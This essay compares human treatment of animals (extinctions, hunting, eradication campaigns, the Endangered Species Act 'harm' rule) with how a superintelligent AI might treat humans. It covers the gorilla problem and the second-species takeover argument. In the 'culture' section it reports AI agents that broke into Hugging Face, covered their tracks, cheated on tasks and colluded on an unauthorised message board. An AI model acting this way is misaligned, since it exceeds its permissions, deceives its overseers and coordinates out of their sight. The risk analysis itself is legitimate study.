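# How Humans Have Treated Weaker Species, and What It Suggests About a Superintelligent AI

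## The comparison with animals and the argument built on it

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare humans living alongside a far more capable AI to animals living alongside humans. Humans have driven some species extinct and bred others in enormous numbers for food. They keep a few as companions, set aside land for others, and pay no attention to most. The comparison raises the questions of whether humans could end up in the animals' position and, if they did, which of these fates they would meet.

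A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every kind of thinking. Nobody has built one. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect one soon after AI has abilities as general as a person's, and they note that the leading AI companies are openly trying to build AI that general. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as its makers intend.

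A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its makers and other people want. This can come about by accident. Developers do not write out a modern AI's behaviour rule by rule. They start with a random system and adjust it over and over in the direction of the behaviour they want, and according to AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, they do not understand the mechanisms that come out of this process. (AI Impacts is a research group that collects evidence and arguments about the future of AI.)

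Much of the worry is that a superintelligent AI would be indifferent to people, wishing them neither good nor harm, so that their fate would depend on its other aims. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

### The gorilla problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who wrote the leading textbook on AI, gave the comparison its best-known name, the gorilla problem, in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The problem is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on human choices, such as whether governments leave the forest standing and whether anyone pays rangers to catch poachers.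 A gorilla cannot influence these choices and does not know that anyone is making them. In a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Human Compatible*, Russell writes more harshly that chimpanzees and other species "survive only because we deign to allow it."

In 2015, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used chimpanzees to answer the suggestion that people could simply switch off a dangerous AI. Humans have an off switch too, Bostrom said, miming choking, and chimpanzees had good reasons to use it. They never managed to because humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and a superintelligent agent would be better at this than humans are. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once used a similar comparison to argue that the best hope is for humans and machines to merge, because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict.

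### The second-species argument

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, turns the comparison into premises. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster.) It runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans dominate other animals, and can drive them extinct, mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. When humans and other animals want the same land for different uses, humans tend to get their way, and they owe this to their greater mental capacity.
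2. So if a new "species" arrives whose cognitive abilities exceed the human ones, people will no longer control what happens, and most of the future's value will go with that control.
3. AI will be that new "species", overtaking people in cognitive ability.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a shorter version. Its one premise is that artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and its conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith admits that the logic is very far from airtight and values the argument for the intuition it prompts. "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans," he writes. The AI researcher Richard Ngo states the conditions more carefully. He argues that AIs will eventually surpass people at the kinds of tasks that let people keep control, and that if those AIs do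 not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

The premise that intelligence brings dominance is open to question. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, and AI Impacts observes that it is not clear elephants have dominated moths in any sense. If intelligence generally brought dominance, one would expect the more intelligent species among other animals to dominate the less intelligent ones, but nobody has found such a ranking. Defenders can reply that the premise concerns conflicts, mostly over land, and that elephants and moths have few. They can also reply that intelligence may bring little power until a species has enough of it for farming, weapons and long-range planning, and that only humans have reached that point.

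Soares uses the second reply in an interview with the Carnegie Endowment. A chimpanzee's brain is very close to a human's, but humans can do a great deal more. Someone watching the primate lineage develop would have had trouble telling when it was about to produce a civilisation. This seems a fair answer to the moth example. But if only one species ever got past the threshold, the evidence that getting past it brings dominance comes from a single case, in which everything else peculiar to humans was also present.

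The phrase "cognitive abilities" is also vague. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any human, but that doesn't let it dominate anyone. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, went further and argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has more than one dimension. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees either, yet humans still have power over them.

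Russell's answer to Kelly works, since one party can be ahead in the sense that counts without being ahead in every respect. But Russell does not say which respects count. Ngo's wording is better because it specifies the tasks by which people maintain control. These presumably include planning, persuading, inventing and fighting, none of which a calculator can do. This makes the premise hard to deny, but only because it is now close to the truism that whoever is better at getting and keeping control will tend to have it. The argument then depends mainly on whether AI will surpass people at those tasks.

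The strongest objection is that human power comes from culture. A single unarmed person in a rainforest does not dominate gorillas. Humans dominate them because speech, writing and tools let each generation build on what the last one learned, and because thousands of strangers can work on one project. If so, to dominate humans an AI would have to outdo human civilisation as a whole, including its armies and laboratories, rather than just outthink the cleverest individual.

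Defenders reply that the capacity for culture is itself partly a mental ability, which chimpanzees have only in small measure. AI Impacts, in its shorter version of the argument, already credits human dominance to "cognitive and coordination abilities" together. More importantly, defenders say, culture may not stay a human advantage. AI systems learn much of the knowledge people have accumulated by training on an immense body of human writing, and a company can run thousands of copies of one system that exchange messages.

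Some evidence on this point arrived in the summer of 2026. Writing a year after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) (So8res is Soares's username) describe swarms of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that coordinated to cheat on their tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. According to Gioino's *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026), in July roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and often tried to cover their tracks. In TMZ's *A.I. Expert Warns Robots Are Already Exhibiting Human-Like Behavior* (2026), Soares described agents that were supposed to work separately but set up an unauthorised message board, where some pressed others to abandon their missions for the good of the group. He allowed that the human-sounding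 language could partly come from the text in their training. These agents could cooperate without being told to, but they came nowhere near dominating anyone and, as far as anyone knows, caused no lasting harm.

The argument's remaining premise is that AI will overtake humans. Bensinger and colleagues argue that once people automate a mental task, computers usually come to do it far better than people, with little or no pause at the human level. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practice by playing itself millions of times. Diplomacy and war don't allow such practice, so control of the world is a bigger step from Go than the example suggests.

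Calling AI systems a "species" also obscures the fact that rival companies build them for different customers, and that the systems need not share any interest against humans. In discussing a related argument, AI Impacts suggests that people could keep track of which systems are trustworthy and make them compete for users, much as people avoid being overpowered by companies that are more competent than any individual. This is a serious suggestion, but rivalry among the strong does not always help the weak. Gorillas have benefited very little from centuries of competition between human nations.

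### Control and treatment

The two versions of the argument on AI Impacts' sites have different conclusions. The longer one ends with humans losing control and the future losing most of its value, while the shorter one ends only with AI dominating humans.

The claim about control is that the stronger party's abilities let it decide the weaker party's fate. The claim about treatment concerns what the stronger party decides, which depends on its goals. Dodos and mountain gorillas both came to be at the mercy of humans, but the dodo is extinct, while the mountain gorilla has national parks, armed guards and visiting tourists. So one can accept that a superintelligence would decide humanity's fate and still have no idea what it would decide.

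AI Impacts objects that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones today without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries have eventually gained independence. The first point bears only on the claim about treatment and leaves the claim about control standing. The second does bear on control, since it suggests that a weaker party can win it back. But colonised peoples had the same kind of mind as their colonisers, could learn their methods and use their weapons, and could appeal to their consciences. No animal has regained its independence in this way, and the two sides disagree about whether humans under a superintelligence would be more like colonised peoples or gorillas.

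For people who care about self-government, the claim that humans would lose control is reason enough to worry. Ngo fears that humanity would lose the ability to create a valuable and worthwhile future, which could happen even if people lived as comfortably as well-fed pets. Those worried about extinction or suffering also need the claim about treatment, which requires looking at what humans have done with their power over animals.

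### What the animal record can be evidence for

People draw on the animal record in three ways, which require different amounts of proof. The least demanding is to show that something is possible. One species that humans destroyed unintentionally is enough to refute the general claim that a more intelligent being would naturally be kind to a less intelligent one, or would have no reason to bother it. The example does not show how likely such an outcome is. Carlsmith's line about chimpanzees works in this way, giving a reason for caution but no basis for estimating a probability.

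A more ambitious use of the comparison is to estimate how often the stronger party destroys, exploits or spares the weaker one. This requires a reference class, the set of past cases from which one estimates how a new case will turn out. The estimate changes a great deal depending on whether the class includes every species humans have met, only large mammals, or only species that stood in the way of something people wanted. Even a perfect count, which might cover millions of weaker species, would include only one stronger party, humans. It would therefore be good evidence of how the fate of animals varies under humans, but almost no evidence of how it would vary under some other kind of ruler.

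The remaining use of the comparison is to find a mechanism and see whether it would also operate with an AI. Suppose a farmer drains a marsh to grow wheat and kills the frogs in it. The farmer's goal has nothing to do with frogs, but achieving it uses up the habitat they need. The frogs cannot retaliate, and the farmer does not care about them enough to give up the wheat. If all of this were true of an AI and the people in its way, we should expect the same result, even if the AI were unlike a farmer in other respects.

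This is also how to judge a disanalogy, a difference between two cases that weakens an inference from one to the other. It makes no difference to the farmer's story that an AI is made of silicon. But humans, unlike frogs, can talk, trade and help design the stronger party, and this might make a large difference because it could change what the AI cares about or what it would lose by ignoring humans.

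### The comparison in public, September 2026

The argument found a much larger audience in September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, published on 15 September, Soares (2026) wrote that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die. Soares added that a weaker view, that rushing to superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of human extinction, had become mainstream among AI researchers. AI Impacts' list, which reflects earlier opinion, includes median estimates from groups such as AI researchers and forecasters that put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 0.4% to 5%.

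Soares's estimate is far higher than either figure. He told a podcast that autumn that humanity more likely than not has less than a decade left. Gioino reports that Soares compares the situation to a game of chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, where he is sure who would win but less sure which piece would deliver checkmate. His claim is about who would end up in control, and it doesn't require predicting how.

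On 1 October the American advocacy group Rise for Animals published *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?*, which quotes Soares from a recent interview describing AI "treating humans like we treat any other animal". In this scenario AI accumulates power, consumes critical resources and leaves the world uninhabitable for people, with the apology "Sorry, it's nothing personal." One of the news anchors said that when she finds an ant in her kitchen she kills it and puts down poison, though she does not hate ants. By then, describing AI as a species had spread well beyond specialists. In *AI, animals and us*, a Winnipeg newspaper column, Laidlaw (2026) refers to AI as a "digitally superintelligent species" and calls for people to re-evaluate the ethos of humanity.

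Rise for Animals argues that AI learns from human text that greater intelligence entitles one being to use another, and that it could apply this lesson to humans, even to the point of farming them. Soares instead describes a danger from indifference. The AI in his scenario would displace people because it had a use for the land, water and energy they live on, whatever it thought of them, just as people have displaced a great many animals. If AI learns contempt for the weak from its training, kinder people and kinder texts should help. But Soares said in a separate interview with Tucker Carlson that nobody yet knows how to make AI care about people at all, and if he is right, improving the texts would not be enough.

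## Extinctions caused by habitat loss, hunting and introduced species

Most people who have helped drive a species extinct did not intend to. In by-product harm, people destroy something the animal needs while pursuing an unrelated aim, as when a farmer drains the frogs' marsh to plant wheat. In harm through use, people want the animal for its meat, skin or feathers, and take more than the survivors can replace. In deliberate extermination, the animal's death is the goal, as when governments paid bounties on wolves.

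The remedies also differ. A cheap substitute for feathers helps a bird that people kill for its feathers, but it does nothing for frogs whose marsh is being drained to grow wheat. Those frogs need someone who wants to keep the marsh or grow the wheat elsewhere. So anyone who uses the history of animal extinctions to predict how a superintelligent AI would behave has to know which kind of harm caused them.

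### How habitat loss kills

Clearing a forest kills some animals outright, but most of the damage comes later. A smaller forest can feed and shelter fewer animals, so their populations shrink. The remaining forest is also usually in pieces. A beetle or a small forest bird may never cross a kilometre of open field, so one large population becomes many small ones. The edges of each piece are drier and windier than the interior, and predators and hunters reach them more easily.

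Small populations die out for reasons that hardly affect large ones. Relatives breed with each other, and harmful genes accumulate. Bad luck also matters. If only five young survive in a year, the chance that all five are the same sex is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or one in sixteen. With fifty young, the chance is less than one in 500 trillion. In a large forest, animals from nearby would refill an empty patch, but they can't reach it when the forest has been broken into fragments.

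Hunting and settlement had eliminated the heath hen, a grouse of the eastern United States, from the mainland by about 1870, leaving one population on the island of Martha's Vineyard. Massachusetts set up a reserve there in 1908, and the birds increased from a few dozen to perhaps 2,000. In 1916 a fire swept the breeding grounds, and a hard winter brought an influx of hawks. Disease followed, and by the late 1920s about a dozen birds were left, nearly all of them male. The last one disappeared in 1932. The reserve had existed for about 25 years by then, but it was created after the species had already been reduced to a single small population, which made it vulnerable to these events.

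Ecologists estimate species losses from clearing with the species–area relation, S = cAᶻ. S is the number of species in an area A, c is a constant that depends on the region and the kind of organism, and z measures how fast the number of species rises with area. For islands and isolated patches, z is often near 0.25. With that value and c = 20, a forest of 10,000 square kilometres would hold 200 species, because the fourth root of 10,000 is 10. If people clear nine-tenths of the forest, 1,000 square kilometres remain. The fourth root of 1,000 is about 5.6, so the formula gives 112 species, an eventual loss of 88, or 44%.

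The constant c cancels out of the percentage of species lost, which depends only on z and the share of forest left. Clearing the first half of the forest eliminates 32 species, and clearing another two-fifths of the original area eliminates 56 more, so the number of species lost per hectare rises as the forest shrinks. The total loss is 29% if z is 0.15 and 55% if z is 0.35.

Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell concluded in 2011 that the formula overestimates extinctions. A surveyor adds a species to the list on finding its first individual, but clearing land removes a species only when it destroys the last one, which usually takes a larger area. Other ecologists dispute the size of the overestimate.

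The formula is also easy to apply to the wrong species. Settlers cleared around half the forest of eastern North America, yet only four of its roughly 200 bird species died out, which critics took as evidence against the method. Stuart Pimm and Robert Askins answered in 1995 that at most 28 of those species lived only in that region, and the others could survive elsewhere. By the formula, halving the habitat of 28 species should eliminate four or five. Because different areas were most heavily cleared at different times, their own calculation predicted fewer losses than the four that occurred. Hunting probably explains part of the excess, since one of the four was the passenger pigeon, which people shot and netted by the million.

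### Which cause does the most damage

Biologists call the immediate causes of a species' decline direct drivers. The main ones are habitat loss, hunting and fishing, introduced species, pollution and climate change. Their ranking depends heavily on what one counts.

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps a Red List that grades species by their risk of extinction. After its October 2025 update, the list covered 172,620 species, and IUCN classed 48,646 of them (about 28%) as threatened. That percentage cannot be applied to all species, because the assessed species are not a random sample. Among groups assessed almost completely, about 41% of amphibians are threatened, compared with about one in nine birds.

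Sean Maxwell and colleagues counted the threats that the Red List gave for 8,688 threatened or near-threatened species. Overexploitation affected 72% of them (6,241 species), agriculture 62% and climate change 19%, according to the University of Queensland's *Guns, nets and bulldozers driving species loss* (2016). The percentages add up to more than 100 because many species face several threats. TABLE, a platform for research on food systems, notes that the count treats threats as separate although they interact. For example, a species might survive either warming or habitat loss alone but not both together.

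The 72% includes species threatened by logging as well as hunting, and logging affects about 4,000 of the 6,241 species. The American environmental group NRDC gives as examples the Bioko drill, a West African monkey that people kill for food, and the totoaba, a fish caught for its swim bladder. It also lists the Bornean wren-babbler, a small forest bird that almost nobody hunts but that is threatened by logging. A good part of the "overexploitation" of animals is therefore harm done as a by-product of cutting timber.

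Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, ranked the drivers by their effect on living nature as a whole, including shrinking populations and changed ecosystems as well as species at risk. They screened 45,162 studies and kept the 163 that compared at least two drivers, so that a driver could not rank highest just because more people had researched it. They then ranked the drivers by how each fared against the others in these comparisons.

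Changes in the use of land and sea ranked first, mostly through the spread and intensification of farming. Direct exploitation, such as fishing, logging and hunting, ranked second, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pollution ranked third, and climate change and invasive species ranked significantly below the top two. At sea, exploitation ranked first and climate change second. Nearly 30% of the individual comparisons went against the overall order, so the ranking is a poor guide to what threatens any particular animal. The evidence also came mainly from vertebrates and recent decades.

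The main causes differ for species that have already died out. Kristen Saban and John Wiens analysed 912 plant and animal species that went extinct over the past 500 years. According to the University of Arizona's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, invasive species on islands caused most of these extinctions. Many of the extinct species were molluscs, chiefly snails. *Are we witnessing Earth's sixth mass extinction?* gives the example of the rats, pigs and goats that people brought to islands such as Hawaii, where native species had evolved without such animals.

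These findings fit together because the causes act at different speeds. An island snail may live in a single valley, and one introduced predator can reach all of it within years. A continental species usually has a wide range, which people convert piece by piece over generations, so habitat loss threatens many species long before it drives them extinct. Wiens likewise cautions in *What new extinction data reveal about the state of life on Earth* (2025) that past extinctions do not reflect current and future threats. A count of extinct species alone suggests that people harm other species mainly by carelessly spreading animals such as rats. Threatened species are better evidence of today's behaviour, and they suggest that people do harm mainly by competing for land and consuming wild species.

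### How fast species are disappearing

The 912 extinctions recorded over five centuries come to fewer than two a year, but many other species have surely vanished without anyone recording them. Biologists have formally assessed only about 7.5% of known plants and animals, and they have barely studied the arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives), which make up three-quarters of animal species.

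Extinction rates can be measured more reliably for mammals because their records have few large gaps. About 80 of some 5,500 mammal species have died out since 1500. Over 500 years, 5,500 species amount to 2.75 million species-years, so the rate is about 29 extinctions per million species-years. Gerardo Ceballos, Paul Ehrlich and colleagues (2015) used a deliberately high estimate of the normal rate, two per million species-years. Compared with that estimate, mammals have been dying out about fifteen times faster than normal. For vertebrates over the past century, they estimated a rate up to 100 times the normal one.

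Saban and Wiens found that extinction rates in many groups have fallen since a peak roughly a century ago. Wiens and Saban's *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (2025) makes a similar case for whole genera, which are groups of related species. A rate can fall from its peak and still be far above normal, so these findings do not contradict Ceballos and Ehrlich. Nor do they show that people have become less dangerous, since conservation has saved some species and rats have already wiped out many of the island species that could not survive alongside them. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) reports Saban's worry that comparing the present to an asteroid strike makes the problem seem insurmountable.

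### Hunting the great auk

The great auk is a clear example of a species that people harmed by using it. It was a flightless black-and-white seabird of the North Atlantic, about 75 centimetres tall. It swam very well but walked badly, and it bred on a few rocky islands where sailors could herd it by the hundred.

Ships' crews killed great auks for fresh meat from the sixteenth century on. In the eighteenth century, traders also wanted the feathers for bedding. Crews spent whole summers on Funk Island, off Newfoundland, scalding the birds to loosen their feathers and burning the carcasses as fuel. George Cartwright, a trader in Labrador, described this in 1785 and warned that the killing would soon reduce the breed to almost nothing. So people knew the danger, and some authorities tried to restrict the killing, but each crew could expect the next crew to take any bird it spared.

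Hunters normally give up on an animal before the last one dies, because finding the survivors costs more than they are worth. This didn't save the great auk, because men who came for fish or other seabirds could kill an auk on the same trip with almost no extra effort, and museums and private collectors began paying more for skins and eggs as the bird became rare. In 1830 a volcanic eruption sank one of the last breeding islands, off Iceland, and the survivors moved to a nearby rock called Eldey. In June 1844 Icelandic fishermen landed there to get specimens for a dealer, and two of them caught and strangled the last confirmed breeding pair.

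The collectors were anything but uninterested in the great auk. They valued it highly, in a form that required it to be dead.

### The large animals of the Ice Age

Hunting may also have caused a much larger wave of extinctions. Between roughly 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, about two-thirds of the genera of land mammals heavier than 44 kilograms disappeared, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and, in Australia, marsupials the size of a rhinoceros. The geoscientist Paul Martin argued from the 1960s onwards that human hunters wiped them out, an idea known as overkill. Others blame the severe swings in climate at the end of the last glacial period.

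The best evidence for overkill is the geographic pattern of the losses. Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside human hunters, lost the fewest genera. Australia and the Americas, which people reached late, lost the most. Large animals had also survived many earlier swings between cold and warm climates. Mammoths lived on Wrangel Island, in the Arctic Ocean, until about 4,000 years ago, thousands of years after they had vanished from the mainland. Archaeologists have found no sign of people on the island before the mammoths died out.

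Supporters of the climate explanation reply that archaeologists have found few sites in North America where people clearly killed the extinct animals. Nearly all of those sites involve mammoths or mastodons, and many of the extinct genera have none. The North American losses also happened around the time of an abrupt cooling that began about 12,900 years ago. Eline Lorenzen and colleagues (2011) compared ancient DNA with past climates and human ranges and found that the causes of decline differed between species. Climate alone could account for the loss of the woolly rhinoceros and the Eurasian musk ox, while people seemed to have contributed to the decline of wild horses and steppe bison.

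Large animals breed slowly, so even light hunting could have wiped them out, and the scarcity of kill sites counts less against overkill than it may seem to. If a population can grow by 4% a year and hunters kill 5%, it shrinks by about 1% a year, halves in 70 years and falls from 10,000 animals to one in about 900. A hunter would notice little change from one year to the next. The geographical pattern makes people the likelier main cause in Australia and the Americas, with climate mattering more in northern Eurasia, but researchers still disagree. If overkill is right, people were wiping out species by hunting them long before they had farms or cities, quite possibly without knowing it.

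### Did people do it through indifference?

Writers on AI often say that humans exterminate other species through indifference rather than malice. Stephen Hawking gave the example of an engineer with nothing against ants whose dam floods an anthill. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that an AI need neither love nor hate you to find another use for your atoms. The two examples describe different kinds of harm, though people quote them as if they made the same point. Hawking's ants are harmed as a by-product of the dam, while Yudkowsky's victims are harmed because the AI uses their atoms.

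The claim is right about malice, since very few people have wanted a species gone, outside deliberate campaigns against predators, pests and diseases. Farmers and loggers, who do much of the damage today, mostly fit Hawking's picture of indifference. Feather hunters can also count as indifferent, since they had no ill will toward the birds.

Animals that nobody wants are safe wherever nobody needs the land, but distance does not protect animals that people hunt. Men rowed out to a rock in the Atlantic for the last great auks. For a superintelligent AI to treat people like hunted animals, it would have to want something that it could get more easily from them than elsewhere. That is unlikely to be their atoms, since all living people together weigh around 400 million tonnes, while mines produce more than two billion tonnes of iron ore a year. Labour or information would be more plausible,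 but an AI that wanted those would have some reason to keep people alive. Harm as a by-product, which Soares fears, is more worrying, and it depends on whether the AI would need what people live on.

Introduced species fit neither picture well. The sailors whose ships carried rats ashore had no project that required the death of island birds, and often they didn't know that rats had landed. Some introductions were well meant. From the 1950s, officials released the rosy wolf snail, a predator from the southeastern United States, on Pacific islands to control another snail that ate crops. It ate the native tree snails instead and wiped out dozens of species. The officials lacked knowledge, so kinder ones could easily have made the same mistake.

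A superintelligence would presumably foresee consequences far better than a colonial agriculture department, so this sort of accident should become less likely as an AI's abilities grow. But an AI able to release something that spreads by itself before it could predict the results would be in much the same position as those officials, and good intentions towards people would not be enough to prevent the harm.

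Most recorded extinctions struck species confined to one island, while the eight billion humans are spread across every continent. To wipe out humanity as a by-product of its other activities, an AI would have to change the whole planet, not just one area. A large population doesn't guarantee survival, though. The passenger pigeon went from billions of birds to none within about half a century, and the last one died in a Cincinnati zoo in 1914.

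### Is destroying a home the same as harming the animal?

In the United States, it has become a legal question whether harm to animals should count as harm when it is a by-product of other activity. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids anyone to "take" an endangered animal, and Congress defined the word with ten verbs, including hunt, shoot, trap, kill and harm. In 1975 the Fish and Wildlife Service, which enforces the law for land animals, interpreted "harm" to include damage to habitat. In 1981 it narrowed the definition to damage that kills or injures wildlife, for instance by seriously disrupting breeding or feeding, but a logger could still break the law without touching an animal.

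The Supreme Court upheld this definition in 1995 in *Sweet Home*. Courts then followed a doctrine called *Chevron*, accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law even if it was not the best one. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that the other nine verbs all describe acts aimed at particular animals, so "harm" should too. The Court abandoned *Chevron* in 2024, and the Trump administration then adopted Scalia's reasoning and withdrew the definition.

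The government argues in the Federal Register's *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026) that other parts of the Act already address habitat. They forbid federal agencies to destroy critical habitat and let the government buy land. These provisions would be less necessary if "take" already covered habitat. The Department of the Interior (2026) presents the change as a return to the text of the law that spares landowners needless burdens.

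Opponents also argue from the text. In 1982 Congress created permits for takings that are incidental to a lawful activity, which would be odd if every taking had to be intentional. The government answers that such permits suit cases like a fishing crew that nets an endangered fish along with its intended catch.

The change took effect on 14 September 2026. On the same day the service's director, Brian Nesvik, told staff in a memo that injuring an animal, however seriously, is not a "take" unless the harm is intended. According to the memo's examples, quoted in the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Directive Would Allow Killing of Endangered Wildlife* (2026), felling a tree does not "take" the bats roosting in it unless the purpose is to kill or catch them, and "a vessel that inadvertently strikes a whale has not taken it." The memo therefore reaches well beyond habitat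 loss, since the whale is killed by a direct blow. Brown reported in *Trump administration says developers, loggers can kill endangered species* that the memo went much further than the government had told the public.

Environmental groups and a coalition of 21 attorneys general have sued over the new rule. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief*, the states argue that the rule is unlawful and eliminates well-established protections for habitat. On 7 October the Justice Department asked federal courts in California and South Carolina to rule quickly and to decide four of the cases in its favour without a trial (Fortozo, 2026, *DOJ defends rule rescinding 'harm' definition*).

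A developer who knows about the bats and fells the tree anyway shows the kind of indifference that worries writers on AI. A rule that only forbade an AI to hurt people on purpose would have the same gap as the new reading of the Act, because the AI could still take away what people need to live while pursuing another goal. A broader rule could forbid too much, however. Ranchers complained that the old definition made ordinary grazing and fence repairs legally risky, and an AI forbidden to cause any foreseeable injury could hardly build a road, because some people will die on it.

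## Deliberate eradication of pests, diseases and predators

People sometimes set out to kill every member of a species, or to stop a virus from ever infecting anyone again. These campaigns are closer than accidental extinctions to what most people picture when they imagine an AI turning on humanity.

Public health officials distinguish several degrees of success against a disease, which Dowdle defines in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*. Control means reducing the disease to a level that people in the area accept, and working to keep it there. Elimination means reducing it to zero in one region, where preventive measures must continue so that it doesn't return. Eradication means deliberately reducing it to zero worldwide and permanently, after which those measures can stop. Extinction means the germ no longer exists even in a laboratory, and Dowdle knew of no example.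 Other experts call zero in one region "regional eradication", and in that sense the United States announced in 1966 that it had eradicated a fly that was still breeding in Mexico.

People rarely try to eradicate a pest, disease or predator, because the last few survivors usually cost far more to find than the first thousand. They try when the target causes serious harm, they have a method that can reach every survivor, and they believe any remnant would grow back. In 1993, an international task force assessed more than 80 infectious diseases and judged six eradicable.

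### Smallpox and rinderpest

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). It was unusually easy to fight because the virus lived only in humans, nearly everyone who caught it developed an obvious rash, and one vaccination gave years of protection. Health workers traced each patient's contacts and vaccinated them and the people around them, so the virus ran out of people to infect.

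The economic case for eradication depended on eliminating smallpox in every country. In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, pointed out that his country had eliminated the disease but still had to vaccinate everyone in case it came back from abroad. The United States had the same problem and spent about $1 billion a year in today's money on vaccination and border checks. Works in Progress' *How the world wiped out smallpox for under two billion dollars* puts the cost of the eradication campaign at less than two years of that spending. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

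The only other disease that people have eradicated is rinderpest, a virus of cattle and their relatives. In the 1890s it killed most of the cattle in large parts of Africa, and famine followed. Vets eventually had a cheap vaccine that gave lifelong protection, and a later version lasted for weeks without refrigeration. The last known case was in Kenya in 2001, and international agencies declared the disease eradicated in 2011.

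The smallpox virus is not extinct, because laboratories in Atlanta and in Koltsovo, Russia, still keep it frozen. Some scientists want to keep it for research, and others fear that someone else has a hidden stock, a fear that grew when staff at a Maryland laboratory found six forgotten vials in 2014. Those who want it destroyed reply that researchers have the full genetic sequence and can make vaccines without the live virus. A WHO review concluded in 2010 that the stocks served no essential public health purpose, yet governments have repeatedly postponed destroying them. WHO (2026) inspected the Atlanta laboratory this spring and found nothing that needed immediate correction. People have kept even a virus that killed hundreds of millions, once it no longer threatened them and might still be useful.

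### The screwworm and its return

The New World screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living animals, including cattle, deer and occasionally people. The female normally mates only once, so if she mates with a male sterilised by radiation, none of her eggs hatch. In the 1950s the American entomologists Edward Knipling and Raymond Bushland used this against the fly.

Suppose a region has a million wild males and a million wild females, and the population would grow fivefold each generation if left alone. Planes release nine million sterile males per generation, which compete equally with the wild ones for mates. Nine in ten matings then produce no offspring, and the 100,000 females that do breed leave 500,000 of each sex. The next nine million sterile males outnumber the wild ones eighteen to one, so the following generation has about 132,000 of each sex, the one after that about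 9,500, and the next about 50. Unlike shooting or poisoning, the method becomes more effective as the target becomes rarer. But it fails if too few sterile males are released. With three million per generation, a quarter of the females breed and the wild population grows to 1.25 million of each sex.

A trial on Curaçao wiped out the island's screwworm flies in 1954. The campaign then moved through the southern United States, Mexico and Central America, and from 2006 a factory in Panama supplied sterile flies for a barrier against South America, where the screwworm still lives. The screwworm had been eliminated only regionally, so the work had to continue indefinitely. Vargas-Terán and colleagues (2005) estimated the benefit to American producers alone at $796 million a year.

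Dent (2026) reports in *A U.S.-Mexico Partnership Beat Screwworms Once. Why Are They Back?* that the United States and Mexico dissolved their joint commission in 2012 to save money. Mexico closed its backup fly factory the next year, although it cost only about $4 million a year to run.

The Panama barrier failed around 2022, and the country's detections rose from about 25 a year to more than 6,500 in 2023. Nobody is sure why. Entomologists interviewed for FactCheck.org's *Democrats’ and Republicans’ Screwworm Blame Spin* (2026) suspect the factory's flies. The factory had bred the same strain for 16 years, twice as long as they consider wise, and wild females may have come to prefer wild males. In the example above, if sterile males mated a third as often as wild ones, nine million of them would have the effect of only three million, which is too few.

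The New World screwworm fly reached Costa Rica in 2023, Mexico in November 2024 and Texas on 3 June 2026. *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Mexico and Central America had recorded more than 209,400 infested animals and 2,850 infested people by October. *New World screwworm spreading rapidly across Southwestern states* (Gilmer Mirror, 2026) gives 139 US cases by mid-November, in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. The fly was still spreading at the end of the month, and *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) reports that a shortage of sterile flies was hampering the response. The United States is building a $750 million fly factory in Texas.

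The screwworm is the best argument for eradicating a pest completely instead of only controlling it. People controlled the fly for decades, then lost control because they stopped paying attention once they no longer saw the threat.

### Wolves and thylacines

The reasons for killing large predators were weaker. The Massachusetts Bay Colony offered a bounty on wolves in 1630, and from 1915 the federal government employed hunters and trappers, who also used poison. By the mid-twentieth century, wolves survived in the United States outside Alaska only around Lake Superior. Wolves did kill livestock, and a family with a few cows could not easily afford to lose one. But the campaign went far beyond protecting herds. Rangers killed wolves inside Yellowstone National Park, where nobody was ranching, and killed the last ones there in 1926.

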